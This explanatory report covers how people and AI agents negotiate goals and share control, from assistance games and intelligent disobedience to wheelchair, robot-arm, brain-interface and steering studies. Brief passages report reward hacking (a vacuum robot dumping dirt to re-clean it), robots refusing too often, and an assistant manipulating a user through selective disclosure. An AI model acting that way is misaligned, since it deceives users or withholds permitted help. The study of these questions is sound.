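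Ruth and Carl have a partial SharedPlan too. They have agreed on the action and know some of the steps, such as washing the walls and buying paint, but their recipe doesn't yet specify a colour. Grosz and Kraus say that groups need ways to choose recipes and decide who does which part, and that collaborators may have to negotiate responsibilities. Their definitions specify what the parties must end up believing and intending, but don't by themselves determine how Ruth and Carl should reach agreement or whose preference should count for more.

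Grosz and Kraus intended their model as a specification for people who design agents, and did not expect anyone to run the logic directly as a program. They report that the SharedPlan model had already guided the design of a dialogue system. They also cite Nicholas Jennings, who adapted the theory of joint persistent goals for industrial multi-agent systems. They say his implementation showed the advantage of giving agents an explicit model of the intentions that collaboration requires, particularly when the agents have incomplete information and face unexpected events.

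## Why do goals have to be negotiated and not simply given?

An agent can get a goal from a person through instruction, inference or negotiation, and people often confuse the three. In instruction, the person states a goal and the agent pursues it as stated. In inference, the agent works out the goal from what the person does or says, and the person may not notice. In negotiation, both sides make proposals, raise objections and revise, and the goal they settle on may differ from the one the person started with.

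*From Woofs to Words* (Hayamizu, DeFazio et al., 2026) describes a robotic guide dog that shows the difference between giving a goal and negotiating one. A blind handler who says "take me to the kitchen" is giving an instruction. If she says "I'm thirsty", the system plans a route to each suitable place rather than inferring that she wants water and setting off for the nearest fountain. It tells her that the kitchen is about three minutes away through one door and the fountain is one minute away with no doors, and she chooses. If she turns down every plan, the system asks her to rephrase the request. The robot gives her information she didn't have, and she can change her mind about where to go.

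Their human study provides little evidence about whether such exchanges help. Every participant asked for the same conference room, so nobody had to choose between destinations, and an operator secretly drove the robot. Ratings for ease of communication rose from 4.33 out of 5 when the robot was silent on the way to 4.50 when it described both the plan and the surroundings, while ratings for safety fell from 4.00 to 3.83. The study had too few participants to draw much from either difference.

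For Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, uncertainty about a fact calls for inquiry, competing proposals call for deliberation, and only conflicting interests call for negotiation. The broad sense of "negotiation" covers all three, but it helps to know which one a situation calls for. If the man with the busy week thinks his report is due at noon on Thursday and the assistant has it down for midnight, they should look up the deadline instead of negotiating a compromise.

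### Why an instruction is not enough

Instructions are incomplete. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the examples of King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and a textbook vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt. The robot earns the most reward by repeatedly dumping the same dirt and cleaning it up. "Organise my week" has similar gaps. The man giving this instruction could make it longer, but he takes many things for granted and doesn't know which of them the assistant is missing, such as the school concert.

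People also find out what they want as the work goes on. *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 106 papers, cites a study by Newman and colleagues in which the preferences people stated at the start of a session often diverged from their later behaviour and drifted over time. Sometimes the change is sudden. In *What do we think we are doing*, Shalev and Oron-Gilad (2015) imagine Mrs Brown, who is 80, carrying a recliner to the porch with her household robot, Rupert. When the phone rings and she wants to answer it, Rupert has to recognise that the goal has changed and pause. The man might change his mind more slowly. He may not realise that he would rather postpone the dentist until he sees a draft of the week with no free morning.

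The agent may know of an obstacle that the person doesn't. Mrs Brown wants a pillow from the top cupboard, which the robot Rupert can't reach. In Shalev and Oron-Gilad's version, Rupert tells her so, warns her that climbing up herself would be dangerous, and suggests calling her son or using a pillow from a lower shelf. Only she knows why she wanted the first pillow and whether the lower one will do instead, so neither of them has enough information to settle the matter alone.

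Finally, the client, the colleagues at the budget meeting and the man's daughter all have claims on some of the same hours. Even a perfect model of what the man wants would leave out what they want and what he owes them. Conflicts between people's claims can be much more serious than a diary clash. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a patient asking a nurse robot for a glass of water while another patient nearby shows signs of cardiac arrest.

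Good inference could fill many of the gaps in an instruction, and it can follow some changes of mind. It helps much less with hidden obstacles and other people's claims, because the user doesn't have the missing information.

### The assistance game

The assistance game is the best-developed theory of an agent that serves a goal it hasn't been told. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced it under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers from someone's actions what reward, or measure of success, they seem to be pursuing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find two faults with using it to build a helper. First, a robot that learns from watching people in the morning that they want coffee could adopt that goal as its own and try to get coffee for itself instead of for them. Second, the method assumes that the person acts as efficiently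 as possible while the robot watches, but making a cup of coffee quickly is a poor way to teach someone to make it.

In their game, a human H and a robot R act in the same world. A parameter θ describes what the human wants. H observes θ at the start and R does not, though both know how likely each value was beforehand. At each step *t* both see the state of the world *s*, both choose an action *a*, and both receive the same reward. They try to maximise

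J = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ) ]

where E is the expected value and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The robot is therefore paid for achieving the human's goal while being unsure what it is. This gives it a reason to learn, and gives the human a reason to teach.

In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. The human makes two items, and then the robot can make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. Suppose θ is 0.52, so the human slightly prefers paperclips. If she ignored the robot, she would make two paperclips, for a reward of 1.04. But a robot that took this as her best effort would conclude that she strongly favours paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each, her own items are worth only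 1, but the robot can learn that she is nearly indifferent and make 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.04 on her own items and gains 3.2 on the robot's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that acting as though the robot weren't there is, in general, not the best policy for the human.

They also prove that the two players' problem reduces to a planning problem for a single decision-maker who can't see θ. The robot needs to remember only the current state and its belief about θ, not the whole history. The calculations still grow quickly, and for years researchers solved only toy versions with fewer than 20 possible goals.

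*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) solved an assistance game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Its assistant helps a player build a house in Minecraft without seeing the plan. Each correct block placed or removed earns a point, and each mistake loses one. PPO, a standard trial-and-error method, learned to do almost nothing because most of its early guesses were wrong and lost points. AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. One network learns to predict the finished house and the player's next moves, and a search procedure uses those predictions to compare possible actions.

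With a simulated player, AssistanceZero built about 26% of the house and saved the player around 65 actions out of 245. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert built about 3%. Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. They particularly liked how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. For example, when it had built the walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

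The assistant's inference is impressive, and the player did some teaching, but the player had a transparent blueprint of the house on the screen from the beginning. The assistant could discover the goal but had no way to suggest a better one. Laidlaw and colleagues sketch a version for language models, in which chat messages are the moves and a hidden task description is the goal. They argue that the usual training method discourages clarifying questions because it rewards single responses that human raters like, and that rewarding the outcome of a whole conversation would encourage such questions.

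### When a question is worth its cost

A small example shows the reason for asking. The assistant has to move one of Tuesday's two appointments, and it is 70% confident that the man would rather keep the client call. Suppose a right guess gains 10 points, a wrong one loses 20 because he has to apologise to the client, and a question loses 2 because it takes time and attention.

- **Acting:** 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1
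- **Asking:** 10 − 2 = 8

At confidence *p*, acting is worth 30*p* − 20 points. Asking is worth 8, so acting is better only when *p* is above about 93%. More generally, a question is worth asking if it loses fewer points than the chance of a mistake multiplied by 30, the difference in points between a right and a wrong guess. At 70% confidence, the man should be willing to give up as many as 9 points to ask.

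The threshold depends on how much harm a wrong move or an interruption would do. If he can undo a wrong move with one click, so that the loss is 1 instead of 20, the assistant should act above 82%. If he is giving a presentation and an interruption means a loss of 6, the threshold for the original decision falls to 80%.

The calculation also holds only if he knows the answer. Suppose there is only an 80% chance that he will still agree with his answer on Tuesday. Asking is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 − 2 = 2, hardly better than guessing. The assistant might do more good by showing him two drafts of the week, since that could help him decide.

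### What the assistance game leaves out

In the original game, θ is the only private information. Both players see the same world, so the robot can never know about an obstacle that the human has missed. θ also stays fixed, so the human never discovers that she wants something else. The robot's reward is exactly hers, so a third person's claim counts only if she cares about it.

The robot can still depart from an order, but only because it believes she would prefer it to. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that if people sometimes give orders that don't match their own preferences, a robot that infers and acts on those preferences can always do better than one that obeys literally. This advantage depends on a good model of the person, and performance suffers when the robot is wrong about which features of the outcome she cares about or how rational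 she is. Milli and colleagues suggest that robots should err on the side of obedience.

Later models fill some of the gaps. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) studies games in which the human and the assistant can each observe things the other doesn't. A wheelchair, for example, could detect a wet floor behind the kitchen door that its user doesn't know about. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) has one robot serve several people who want different things. Results from voting theory then apply, and people may gain by misrepresenting their preferences. A colleague who would merely like to keep the budget meeting on Tuesday might tell the assistant that no other day is possible. Fickinger and colleagues explore whether people have less reason to mislead when they must show their preferences through choices that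 require them to give something up.

With these additions, the agent can warn her about the floor for her sake or balance several people's wishes, but it still has no reason of its own to refuse. Bargaining, which Bratman treats as a normal part of sharing an intention, needs two parties who can each say no. A standing duty that a particular order doesn't cancel, such as keeping someone safe, could give an agent a reason to refuse even if it has no desires of its own.

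### Intelligent disobedience

For about a century, guide dogs have been trained to refuse commands that would lead them and their handlers into danger. *Cocreating guide dog partnerships* (Pemberton, 2019) traces the term "intelligent disobedience" to The Seeing Eye, the first guide dog school in the United States, which opened in 1929. The school used German shepherds, a breed that police and military trainers had drilled for unconditional obedience. Because a guide dog had to be able to refuse, the head trainer, Jack Humphrey, taught instructors to give even "forward" in a warm tone, so that the dog would take it as a request to follow if it was safe.

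*System Configuration and Navigation of a Guide Dog Robot* (2022) explains that a guide dog's handler is responsible for knowing the way and also judges from sound and touch whether it is safe to move. The dog refuses to move when it has noticed something the handler hasn't, such as a speeding car or a sudden drop. *See Spot Guide* (2024), a study of a robot dog as a guide, predicts that this kind of refusal will be difficult to train in a machine.

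In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, Mirsky (2025) draws on earlier work with Peter Stone to set out five steps for a machine capable of intelligent disobedience. Suppose a blind woman is walking to a pharmacy with a guide robot and tells it to take the next left.

1. The robot has a global objective that always applies, which is to keep her safe.
2. It identifies her local objective, to reach the pharmacy.
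3. It works out her plan, which is to turn left and then cross the main road.
4. It checks the plan against both objectives. The turn is safe, but the route leads to a crossing that she can't use safely.
5. It mediates, by proposing another route, asking a question or, if necessary, overriding her.

A robot that checked only the immediate command would turn left and then refuse to move at the kerb. She would be safe, but no nearer to the pharmacy. The robot lets her choose another route by speaking up at the corner.

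*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) shows mathematically how refusal alone can fail. A leader proposes moves, and a follower either obeys or disobeys. The leader can tell which moves reach the goal, but only the follower can tell which are harmful. The follower gains a point for blocking a harmful move, loses one for blocking any other, and gets nothing for reaching the goal. Some positions are "safety traps", from which no safe path leads to the goal. There the follower can keep earning points forever by blocking harmful moves, while the leader never reaches the goal. Hornig and Mirsky show that with optimal play the pair still reach the goal whenever a safe path exists. But they assume that the surroundings don't change, and the follower in their basic model can't suggest an alternative.

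An agent that can refuse also needs rules about when the person may insist. Slavkovik and colleagues argue that a machine should always give its reasons for refusing, and that the user's right to override it should depend on those reasons.

| Reason for refusing | Example | Can the user override it? |
|---|---|---|
| The task is impossible | There is no food in the house for a sandwich | No |
| It endangers the user | A surgeon wants an approach that the robot rates as too risky | Yes |
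| It endangers others | An industrial robot would put nearby workers at risk | No |
| It damages the machine | A passenger tells a robot taxi to drive off-road | In an emergency |
| It is illegal, unethical or antisocial | A passenger wants an illegal U-turn on an empty street | Yes, if they understand this and accept liability |
| It is inefficient | Another robot is already due to clean up the spill | In an emergency |

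Slavkovik and colleagues say that a handler should not be able to overrule a robot guide dog that refuses to cross in front of a car. This is hard to reconcile with their general rule, which lets users overrule a refusal that protects only themselves. The general rule seems better if the handler can hear that the car has stopped, but worse if the handler has not heard the car.

The way an agent refuses matters too. In *When Robots Say No*, Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025) gave 54 people short written scenes in which someone asks a robot to do something dangerous, such as lifting a crate above its rated capacity. Participants rated their trust in the robot at 2.84 out of 7 when it complied, 6.11 when it refused with an expression of concern, and 6.20 when it refused and offered an alternative, such as fetching a trolley. All ten scenes were clearly risky, so the ratings don't show how people react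 when a robot refuses something harmless. In a separate simulation, when Kuzmenko and Shvai removed the robot's options to ask for clarification and propose alternatives, its rate of harmful compliance rose from 1.7% to 5.0%, and it became much worse at telling when to refuse. Some of the training methods that made robots safer also made them refuse too often.

### The case against negotiating

Negotiation takes time and may not end. *Alignment-Process-Outcome* (Li, Zhu and Narechania, 2026) compares groups that have a fixed rule for whose view counts with groups that work this out as they go. A group with a rule can move forward even when its members disagree, while groups without one may go back and forth or reach deadlock. For many tasks, such as scheduling a 30-minute meeting at ten, giving an instruction is quicker than discussing the purpose and works well enough.

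Repeated questions also wear people down. Zhu and colleagues report that users have little patience for interruptions that aren't urgent, and that in one study more proactive guidance made people more self-aware but made the agent seem less useful. Calculations like the one for Tuesday's clash can leave this out if they treat each question separately. By that calculation, if the assistant is 90% sure about each of fourteen changes, it should ask about every one as long as the burden of a question is less than 3. The burden of the first may well be 2. By the tenth, the man is probably annoyed enough for it to be 5, or has started to say yes without reading, in which case his answers are worth very little.

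The most serious objection is that an agent able to argue with people can also steer them. Mirsky and colleagues point out that selective disclosure can change someone's decision even if everything they hear is true. Suppose a company trains its assistant to keep users' working hours full. The assistant tells the man, correctly, that the client has already rescheduled twice and that the dentist has another opening next month. It doesn't mention that a colleague could run the budget meeting without him. He gives up the dentist appointment and would later say the decision was his own.

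This objection is hard to answer because one of the best reasons for negotiating also supports it. If people partly work out what they want during a conversation, there may be no earlier, settled preference to compare the result with. One partial test is whether he would stand by his choice after seeing what the assistant left out. Designers can also require the agent to give the drawbacks of every serious option, not only the one it recommends, as the robotic guide dog does for the kitchen and the fountain.

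Giving up negotiation wouldn't remove the agent's influence, though. An assistant that silently infers a goal and acts on it shapes the man's week just as much, and he has less chance to notice. Quick agreement is also risky, Li and colleagues argue, because people and agents may settle early on a mediocre solution. They argue that agents should sometimes introduce "strategic friction" instead of deferring, but they derive this from a conceptual model and haven't tested it on real teams.

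The objections count against negotiating everything. Negotiation is most likely to be worthwhile when a mistake would be serious or hard to undo and each side knows something the other doesn't. Moving a routine appointment rarely meets these conditions, and an order to stop usually doesn't either. If the woman in the wheelchair pulls back on the joystick, the chair should brake first and raise any objection afterwards.

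## How does an agent work out what a person is trying to do?

Suppose a woman is driving a wheelchair whose software has to infer from her joystick pushes alone whether she wants the kitchen door on the left or the bathroom door on the right. She could name the door aloud, but that only works when the goals are few and have names. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) point out in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* that people often choose from a continuum, such as where to set down an object or how big a bite of food to cut.

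### From pushes to probabilities

Before she touches the joystick, the software has no reason to favour either door, so each starts at 50%. She then pushes slightly to the left. Suppose 60% of pushes look like this when someone wants the left door, and 20% when someone wants the right one. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each door:

P(door | push) = P(push | door) × P(door) / P(push)

P(push) is the sum of the numerators for the two doors, which are 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for the left and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 for the right. The probability of the left door therefore rises to 0.30 / 0.40 = 75%. A second push of the same kind raises it to 90%. The update is easier to follow in odds. Each push is three times as likely if the goal is the left door, so the odds go from 1:1 to 3:1 to 9:1.

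The factor of three has to come from a model of how people steer. Javdani and colleagues assume that people are roughly efficient, so the probability of an action falls exponentially with the amount it wastes of some quantity, such as time or distance. If a push to the left wastes 1.1 units more on the way to the right door than on the way to the left one, someone heading for the left door is about three times as likely to push that way, because e^1.1 is about 3.

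*Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems* (Aronson and Short, 2024) describes a version with a "rationality" setting, β, which runs from zero for someone who pushes at random to infinity for someone who never errs. Halving β reduces the factor of 3 to its square root, about 1.7, so the first push raises the probability of the left door only to 63%. The lower setting is probably better for a woman whose hands shake, though the chair will take longer to work out where she is going.

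Some errors come from operating the device rather than from choosing a direction. *Active Intent Disambiguation, Control Interpretation, and Arbitration for Assistive Robotics* (Gopinath, 2022) models the command a person intended separately from the physical action the interface registered, so that the software can correct a slip. In an on-screen navigation task, people finished faster and succeeded more often with this correction.

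The software also has to exclude its own steering from the evidence. If it predicts that she wants the left door, turns the chair left, and then counts that turn as evidence for the prediction, its confidence will keep rising without any new input from her. Javdani and colleagues avoid this by using only the person's inputs as evidence.

### Blending two commands

Once the software has a guess, it can work out how it would steer to that door itself. Policy blending mixes this command with the person's:

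u = (1 − a) · u_human + a · u_agent

Here *u* is the command that reaches the wheels, and *a* is the agent's share of it, which grows with the agent's confidence. One rule is a = 2p − 1, where *p* is the probability of the likelier door. The agent's share is then 0 when *p* is 50%, 0.5 at 75% and 0.8 at 90%.

Suppose the chair's user asks for a left turn of 10 degrees a second, and the software calculates that 30 would take the chair cleanly through the kitchen door. The chair turns at 20 degrees a second after one push and at 26 after two.

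Blending is simple and quick to compute, and it had worked well in earlier studies. But averaging two good commands can produce a bad one. If she steers left around a small table in the hall while the software steers right, the blended command may drive the chair straight into the table. The formula doesn't include a check on the combined command before the chair carries it out.

Blending also gives no help until the software identifies one goal as the most likely. In a cluttered scene, the person may have completed most of the task by then.

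### Helping before the goal is clear

When the woman is still at the far end of the hall, the software doesn't need to know which door she wants. Both are ahead of her, so driving forward helps either way. Javdani and colleagues build their method on this observation. Instead of picking the likeliest goal, the software chooses the action *a* with the lowest expected cost over all of them (in this formula, *a* is an action, not the agent's share):

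a* = argminₐ Σ P(g) · Q_g(x, u, a)

The sum runs over every candidate goal *g*. Q_g is the total cost of taking action *a* now, given the state *x* and her push *u*, and then heading for *g* by the best route.

Suppose driving forward saves one second whichever door she wants. Turning left saves two seconds if she wants the left door and wastes three if she wants the right.

| Probability of the left door | Expected saving from driving forward | Expected saving from turning left |
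|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 second | −0.5 seconds |
| 75% | 1 second | 0.75 seconds |
| 90% | 1 second | 1.5 seconds |

The chair drives forward until the left door's probability passes 80%, then starts to turn. Under the blending rule, it would have done nothing at 50%.

This is called hindsight optimisation because it scores each action as though the software will learn the true goal a moment later. An exact calculation would account for lasting uncertainty, but it isn't feasible when positions and movements are continuous. The shortcut let Javdani and colleagues update the assistance 50 times a second. Its drawback is that the software never acts just to learn more about the goal, because the scoring treats that information as about to arrive anyway.

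They first compared hindsight optimisation with blending on an easy task. Ten people with experience in robotics used two joysticks to make a robot arm grasp a canteen, a block and a cup. The participants were faster and moved the joysticks less with hindsight optimisation, but they felt less in control. One wrote, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own". If anything, they preferred blending.

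The eating task was harder. Javdani and colleagues recruited 23 able-bodied people and analysed data from 22. Each person used a robot arm to line up a fork over one of three bites of food. The joystick controlled only two of the arm's six directions of movement at a time, so people had to keep switching modes. Each person tried direct control, blending, hindsight optimisation and full autonomy five times each.

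People succeeded more often and finished faster with hindsight optimisation than with direct control or blending. Eight of the 22 participants never switched modes when using it. Blending was no better than direct control on success or time, apparently because the software lacked a confident prediction 69% of the time. It took an average of 29.4 seconds to reach the confidence threshold, and by then the person had already tipped the fork to point down, which was the fiddly part. This time people preferred hindsight optimisation to blending. Full autonomy was the fastest, but it chose the bite itself, and one participant complained that it ignored the marshmallow they wanted.

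So people seem to accept a loss of control when the task is hard enough, though two small studies with different robots aren't enough to establish that. A third study analysed data from 26 people who tied ribbons round boxes while a robot stamped them. The software had to predict which box the person would take next and work on a different one. Hindsight optimisation reduced collisions and idle time compared with committing to a prediction, but its effect on total time was mixed.

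Later work added deliberate information-gathering, which Javdani and colleagues had avoided partly because earlier studies suggested that people find it frustrating when a machine treats them as a source of answers. Gopinath's software looks for a position where the person's next input will reveal the most about their goal, moves the robot there and gives the person a turn. If two objects differ only in how far left or right they are, moving the arm sideways shows which one the person wants, but moving it up or down does not. A wheelchair could do something similar by stopping midway between the doors, where even a shaky push would show which door the person intends.

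Gopinath also let people, including people with spinal cord injuries, adjust how the agent's share grows with confidence. A rule like a = 2p − 1 is a designer's guess about how much help someone wants, so it won't necessarily suit everyone.

### Sharing the goal instead of the steering

A designer can also blend goals instead of motor commands, which might be called shared goal setting. The person's input and the software's estimate together set a target, and one controller drives to it. Because that controller plans the whole movement, it can steer round a table on one side or the other.

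Aronson and Short show that in open space, if only the software's action reaches the motors, hindsight optimisation steers the machine towards the average of the candidate goals, weighted by their probabilities. With the doors two metres apart and the left one at 75%, the target is a point in the wall half a metre from the left door. As she keeps pushing left, the target moves towards the left doorway, so the chair will probably never reach the wall, but for a while it heads somewhere she doesn't want to go.

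The woman is now moving an invisible target that the chair follows, rather than steering the chair directly. Aronson and Short compare this to controlling a car's speed only through cruise control. They think this indirect control may explain why people remain dissatisfied with this kind of help even when it makes them faster, which fits the grasping study. The robots in that study added the person's command to the software's, though, so people had somewhat more direct control than in this analysis.

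People also adapt to the assistance. Some participants who liked hindsight optimisation learned to let the arm move mostly on its own and to push only when it drifted towards the wrong object, while those who preferred blending often pushed against the arm. In an earlier study, Aronson and Short found that people explored how the assistance behaved and changed their inputs to get what they wanted. This is a problem for the inference, which relies on the assumption that a push shows where someone wants to go. It may instead show how they have learned to handle the software.

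### When the goal is not on the list

Suppose the woman wants to stop at a shelf between the doors, where her phone is charging, rather than go to either door. She drives almost straight at the shelf, drifting a little to the left because of the tremor. A push like this is unlikely from someone heading to either door, but slightly more likely for the left door (say 12%) than for the right (10%).

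Bayes' rule compares only the goals included in the calculation. Each push multiplies the odds of the kitchen by 1.2, so after twelve pushes they are about 9:1. The software now gives the kitchen a 90% probability, the same as after two firm pushes to the left. Its share of the command is 0.8, and it tries to turn the chair left at 30 degrees a second. To go straight, she would have to request a right turn of 120 degrees a second. If the joystick allows only 60, the chair keeps turning left at 12 degrees a second even with the stick pushed fully to the right.

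The chair can treat those pushes to the right only as evidence that she wants to go to the bathroom. If she keeps resisting, it will stop steering her towards the kitchen and start pulling her towards the bathroom.

Javdani and colleagues saw a mild form of this in the feeding study. The camera sometimes got a bite's position slightly wrong. When people tried to correct the fork, the software kept moving it back to the wrong spot, because the food's true position was, in effect, missing from its set of goals.

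In the case Aronson and Short analyse, the person can't reach some places, whatever they do. The machine always heads into the region the candidate goals enclose, which for two doors is the line between them. The woman can stop at a point on that line by balancing her pushes so that the target stays there, but she can't stop halfway down the hall or turn back.

They also find that confidence can grow without limit. Ten firm pushes to the left make the odds 59,049 to 1, and if she then changes her mind, she needs ten equally firm pushes to the right to bring the odds back to even. They propose letting old evidence fade by multiplying the stored log-odds by a number *k*, between 0 and 1, before each new push. With *k* = 0.5, firm pushes to the left never raise the odds above 9 to 1, and one equally firm push to the right cancels them. Confidence from the weak pushes towards the shelf would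 level off at 59%, which gives the agent a share of only 0.18.

But fading limits how much help people with weak signals get. If her tremor means that each genuine push to the left counts for only 1.7, confidence levels off at 75% and the chair never gives her more than half the help. Aronson and Short had not yet tried the idea with users. Gopinath describes an inference rule with a related property, which returns the goals to even odds when the person stops giving input, so letting go of the joystick clears the software's guess.

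Fading limits the damage but doesn't detect that anything is wrong. A designer can add "neither door" as a third goal to detect this. Suppose the chair initially gives "neither" a probability of 10% and each door 45%, and that half of all pushes are nearly straight when someone wants something straight ahead. After two nearly straight pushes, the probabilities are 69% for "neither", 18% for the left door and 13% for the right, and the chair should stop helping. It is hard to define which movements indicate "neither". If the definition covers almost any movement, a shaky push towards the kitchen will fit it too, and the chair will stop helping the user who most needs it.

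Resistance is another clue to what a person wants. Javdani and colleagues suggest that software should reduce its help when someone keeps pushing against it. All these remedies depend on the software's confidence matching how likely it is to be right, which isn't guaranteed. *Prototyping Co-Control Brain–Computer Interfaces Through Brain-to-Text* finds that current systems for turning brain activity into text are poorly calibrated, meaning the confidence they report doesn't reliably separate their right guesses from their wrong ones. An agent with this flaw that takes more control as its confidence rises will sometimes take the most control when it is wrong.

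### Brain signals and bionic hands

Goal inference matters most to people who can send only a weak or noisy signal. *Blending of brain-machine interface and vision-guided autonomous robotics improves neuroprosthetic arm performance* combined blending with an implanted brain interface. Two people with paralysis in all four limbs moved objects with a robotic arm, and both were more successful when a camera-guided system helped position the hand.

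Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, used a cap of electrodes, which is safer than an implant because it doesn't require brain surgery, but picks up a much noisier signal. Three healthy people and one man with paralysed legs took part. The man attempted to move his left leg, his right leg or both, or kept still, and a decoder turned the four patterns of brain activity into left, right, up and down.

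In one task he had to move a cursor to one of eight targets around a circle and hold it there for half a second. The copilot, software trained in simulation, estimated how likely he was to be aiming for each target and pulled the cursor towards each in proportion. With this help he hit targets 3.9 times as fast, according to the published paper's abstract, or 4.3 times as fast in the earlier preprint. The healthy participants roughly doubled their rate.

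The copilot mainly helped people stay on a target they had already reached. The time to first touch a target didn't fall significantly, but the median time from first touch to a successful hold fell from 4.74 seconds to 0.05.

In each trial of the second task, participants used a robot arm to move one of four coloured blocks to one of four crosses, both chosen at random. The copilot found the blocks and crosses with a camera, and picked up or put down a block whenever the arm came within about 2.5 centimetres of a suitable spot. *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025), the version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, gives the counts in its supplement:

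| Participant | Successes without the copilot | Successes with it |
|---|---|---|
| Man with paralysed legs | 0 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
| Healthy participant 1 | 10 of 32 | 25 of 32 |
| Healthy participant 2 | 3 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Healthy participant 3 | 12 of 32 | 30 of 32 |

Going from none to ten is a real change for him, though he still failed more than two-thirds of the time. The result also comes from only one person. The researchers tested two other people with paralysed legs for a day each, but stopped because these participants' brain signals for leg movements were too weak.

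An outside expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain said that the challenge is to identify the goal someone is pursuing. The tasks made this fairly easy. The cursor copilot was given every possible target in advance, and the arm copilot acted on whatever suitable object was nearby. For activities without set goals, such as drawing freely, Lee and colleagues say that their system works as an ordinary brain interface without a copilot. This avoids the need to identify a goal, as long as someone tells the system that the person is drawing.

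In *Shared Human-Machine Control of an Intelligent Bionic Hand Improves Grasping* (Trout, 2025), a team at the University of Utah added sensors to the fingertips of a commercial bionic hand. The sensors detect when a finger is about to touch something, so the software can work out where each finger should stop, but they can't detect how hard the wearer wants to squeeze.

Because of this, the usual kind of blending failed when the team tried it. Suppose 0 is an open hand, 1 is a closed one, and the software and the wearer each have half the control. If the software's target is 0.5, where the fingers first touch the object, and the wearer wants 0.6 for a firmer grip, the wearer has to signal 0.7. If the software's target is 0.8, the hand can never close beyond 0.9, however hard the wearer tries. The Utah hand therefore shifts control during the grasp. The software has most of it while the fingers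 settle around the object, and the wearer has most of it before that and during the squeeze.

Nine people with intact limbs and four who had lost a hand tested the bionic hand, controlling it with signals from their forearm muscles. According to AllMind's *Shared human-machine control of an intelligent bionic hand improves grasping*, a summary of the paper, shared control raised the success rate for moving a fragile object from about 59% to 89% and reduced the amputees' average grip force from 14.9 to 9.7 newtons. The four amputees also pretended to drink from a cup. They could do this reliably with shared control, but without it they crushed or dropped the cup "every single time", Trout told Michigan Public (2025).

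The team measured mental effort by having people respond to a tactile signal while they used the hand. They responded 60 milliseconds sooner with shared control, and 120 milliseconds sooner in the amputees' task. Trout compares the larger figure to the difference between using a car radio while driving and while parked. One of the paper's reviewers thought the 60-millisecond difference was weak evidence.

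These were short laboratory sessions, and only two of the four amputees normally wore a hand controlled by muscle signals. The reviewers also had doubts about tasks that are not simple grasps. Someone screwing a cap onto a bottle has to keep shifting their fingers and changing the pressure, and a hand that automatically closes on whatever is near might get in the way.

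## How do a person and an agent settle a disagreement while both are acting?

A driver on a country road sees a pothole and steers left to avoid it. Her car's lane-keeping software hasn't detected the pothole and steers right to keep the car in the middle of the lane. Both are already turning the wheel, and they have about a second to settle the disagreement.

### Force on a shared wheel

In haptic shared control, the person and the automation both apply force to the same control, so the person can feel what the automation is doing. *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control* (Wang, Na and colleagues, 2020) contrasts this with indirect shared control, where software takes the driver's input and mixes in its own. The wheelchair's blended joystick control is indirect, so its user sees the chair turn but feels no push against her hand.

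On a shared wheel, each side behaves roughly like a spring that pulls the wheel towards the angle it prefers. Stiffness is the amount of turning force, or torque, that a side adds for each degree the wheel is away from that angle. The wheel settles where the two torques balance:

θ = (k_d · θ_d + k_a · θ_a) / (k_d + k_a)

Here θ_d and θ_a are the target wheel angles of the driver and the automation, and k_d and k_a are their stiffnesses. Suppose the driver wants the wheel 10 degrees to the left and the automation's target is straight ahead. If each has a stiffness of 0.2 newton metres per degree, the wheel settles at 5 degrees. If the driver tenses her arms and triples her stiffness, it settles at 7.5 degrees. But if the designer has set the automation's stiffness to 1.8, the wheel settles at only 2.5 degrees even with the driver's arms tensed, and she has to apply 4.5 newton metres to hold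 it there.

Who prevails therefore depends on stiffness, unless the designer also limits the software's torque. If the software can never apply more than 2 newton metres, the driver can hold the wheel at 10 degrees by applying 2 newton metres herself, however stiff the software is.

The formula is a weighted average, like the one for the wheelchair, where the software's confidence set the weights. On a haptic wheel, the driver sets one of the weights from moment to moment, and she can immediately feel from the resistance that the software is steering in a different direction. In experiments that Wang and colleagues review, continuous force feedback worked better than switching between supervising the car and driving it manually. It also reduced drivers' workload and distraction when they had a second task.

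Force can also shift the balance of control during a task. In *Intention Recognition for Dynamic Role Exchange in Haptic Collaboration* (Kucukyilmaz, Sezgin and Basdogan, 2013), people and a computer jointly tilted a virtual board to roll a ball around it. The computer used the force on the handle to infer how much control the person wanted, and adjusted its share to match. The pairs performed better and more efficiently than when control was always equal. People made better use of the shifting control when visual signals and vibrations showed them who currently had more of it.

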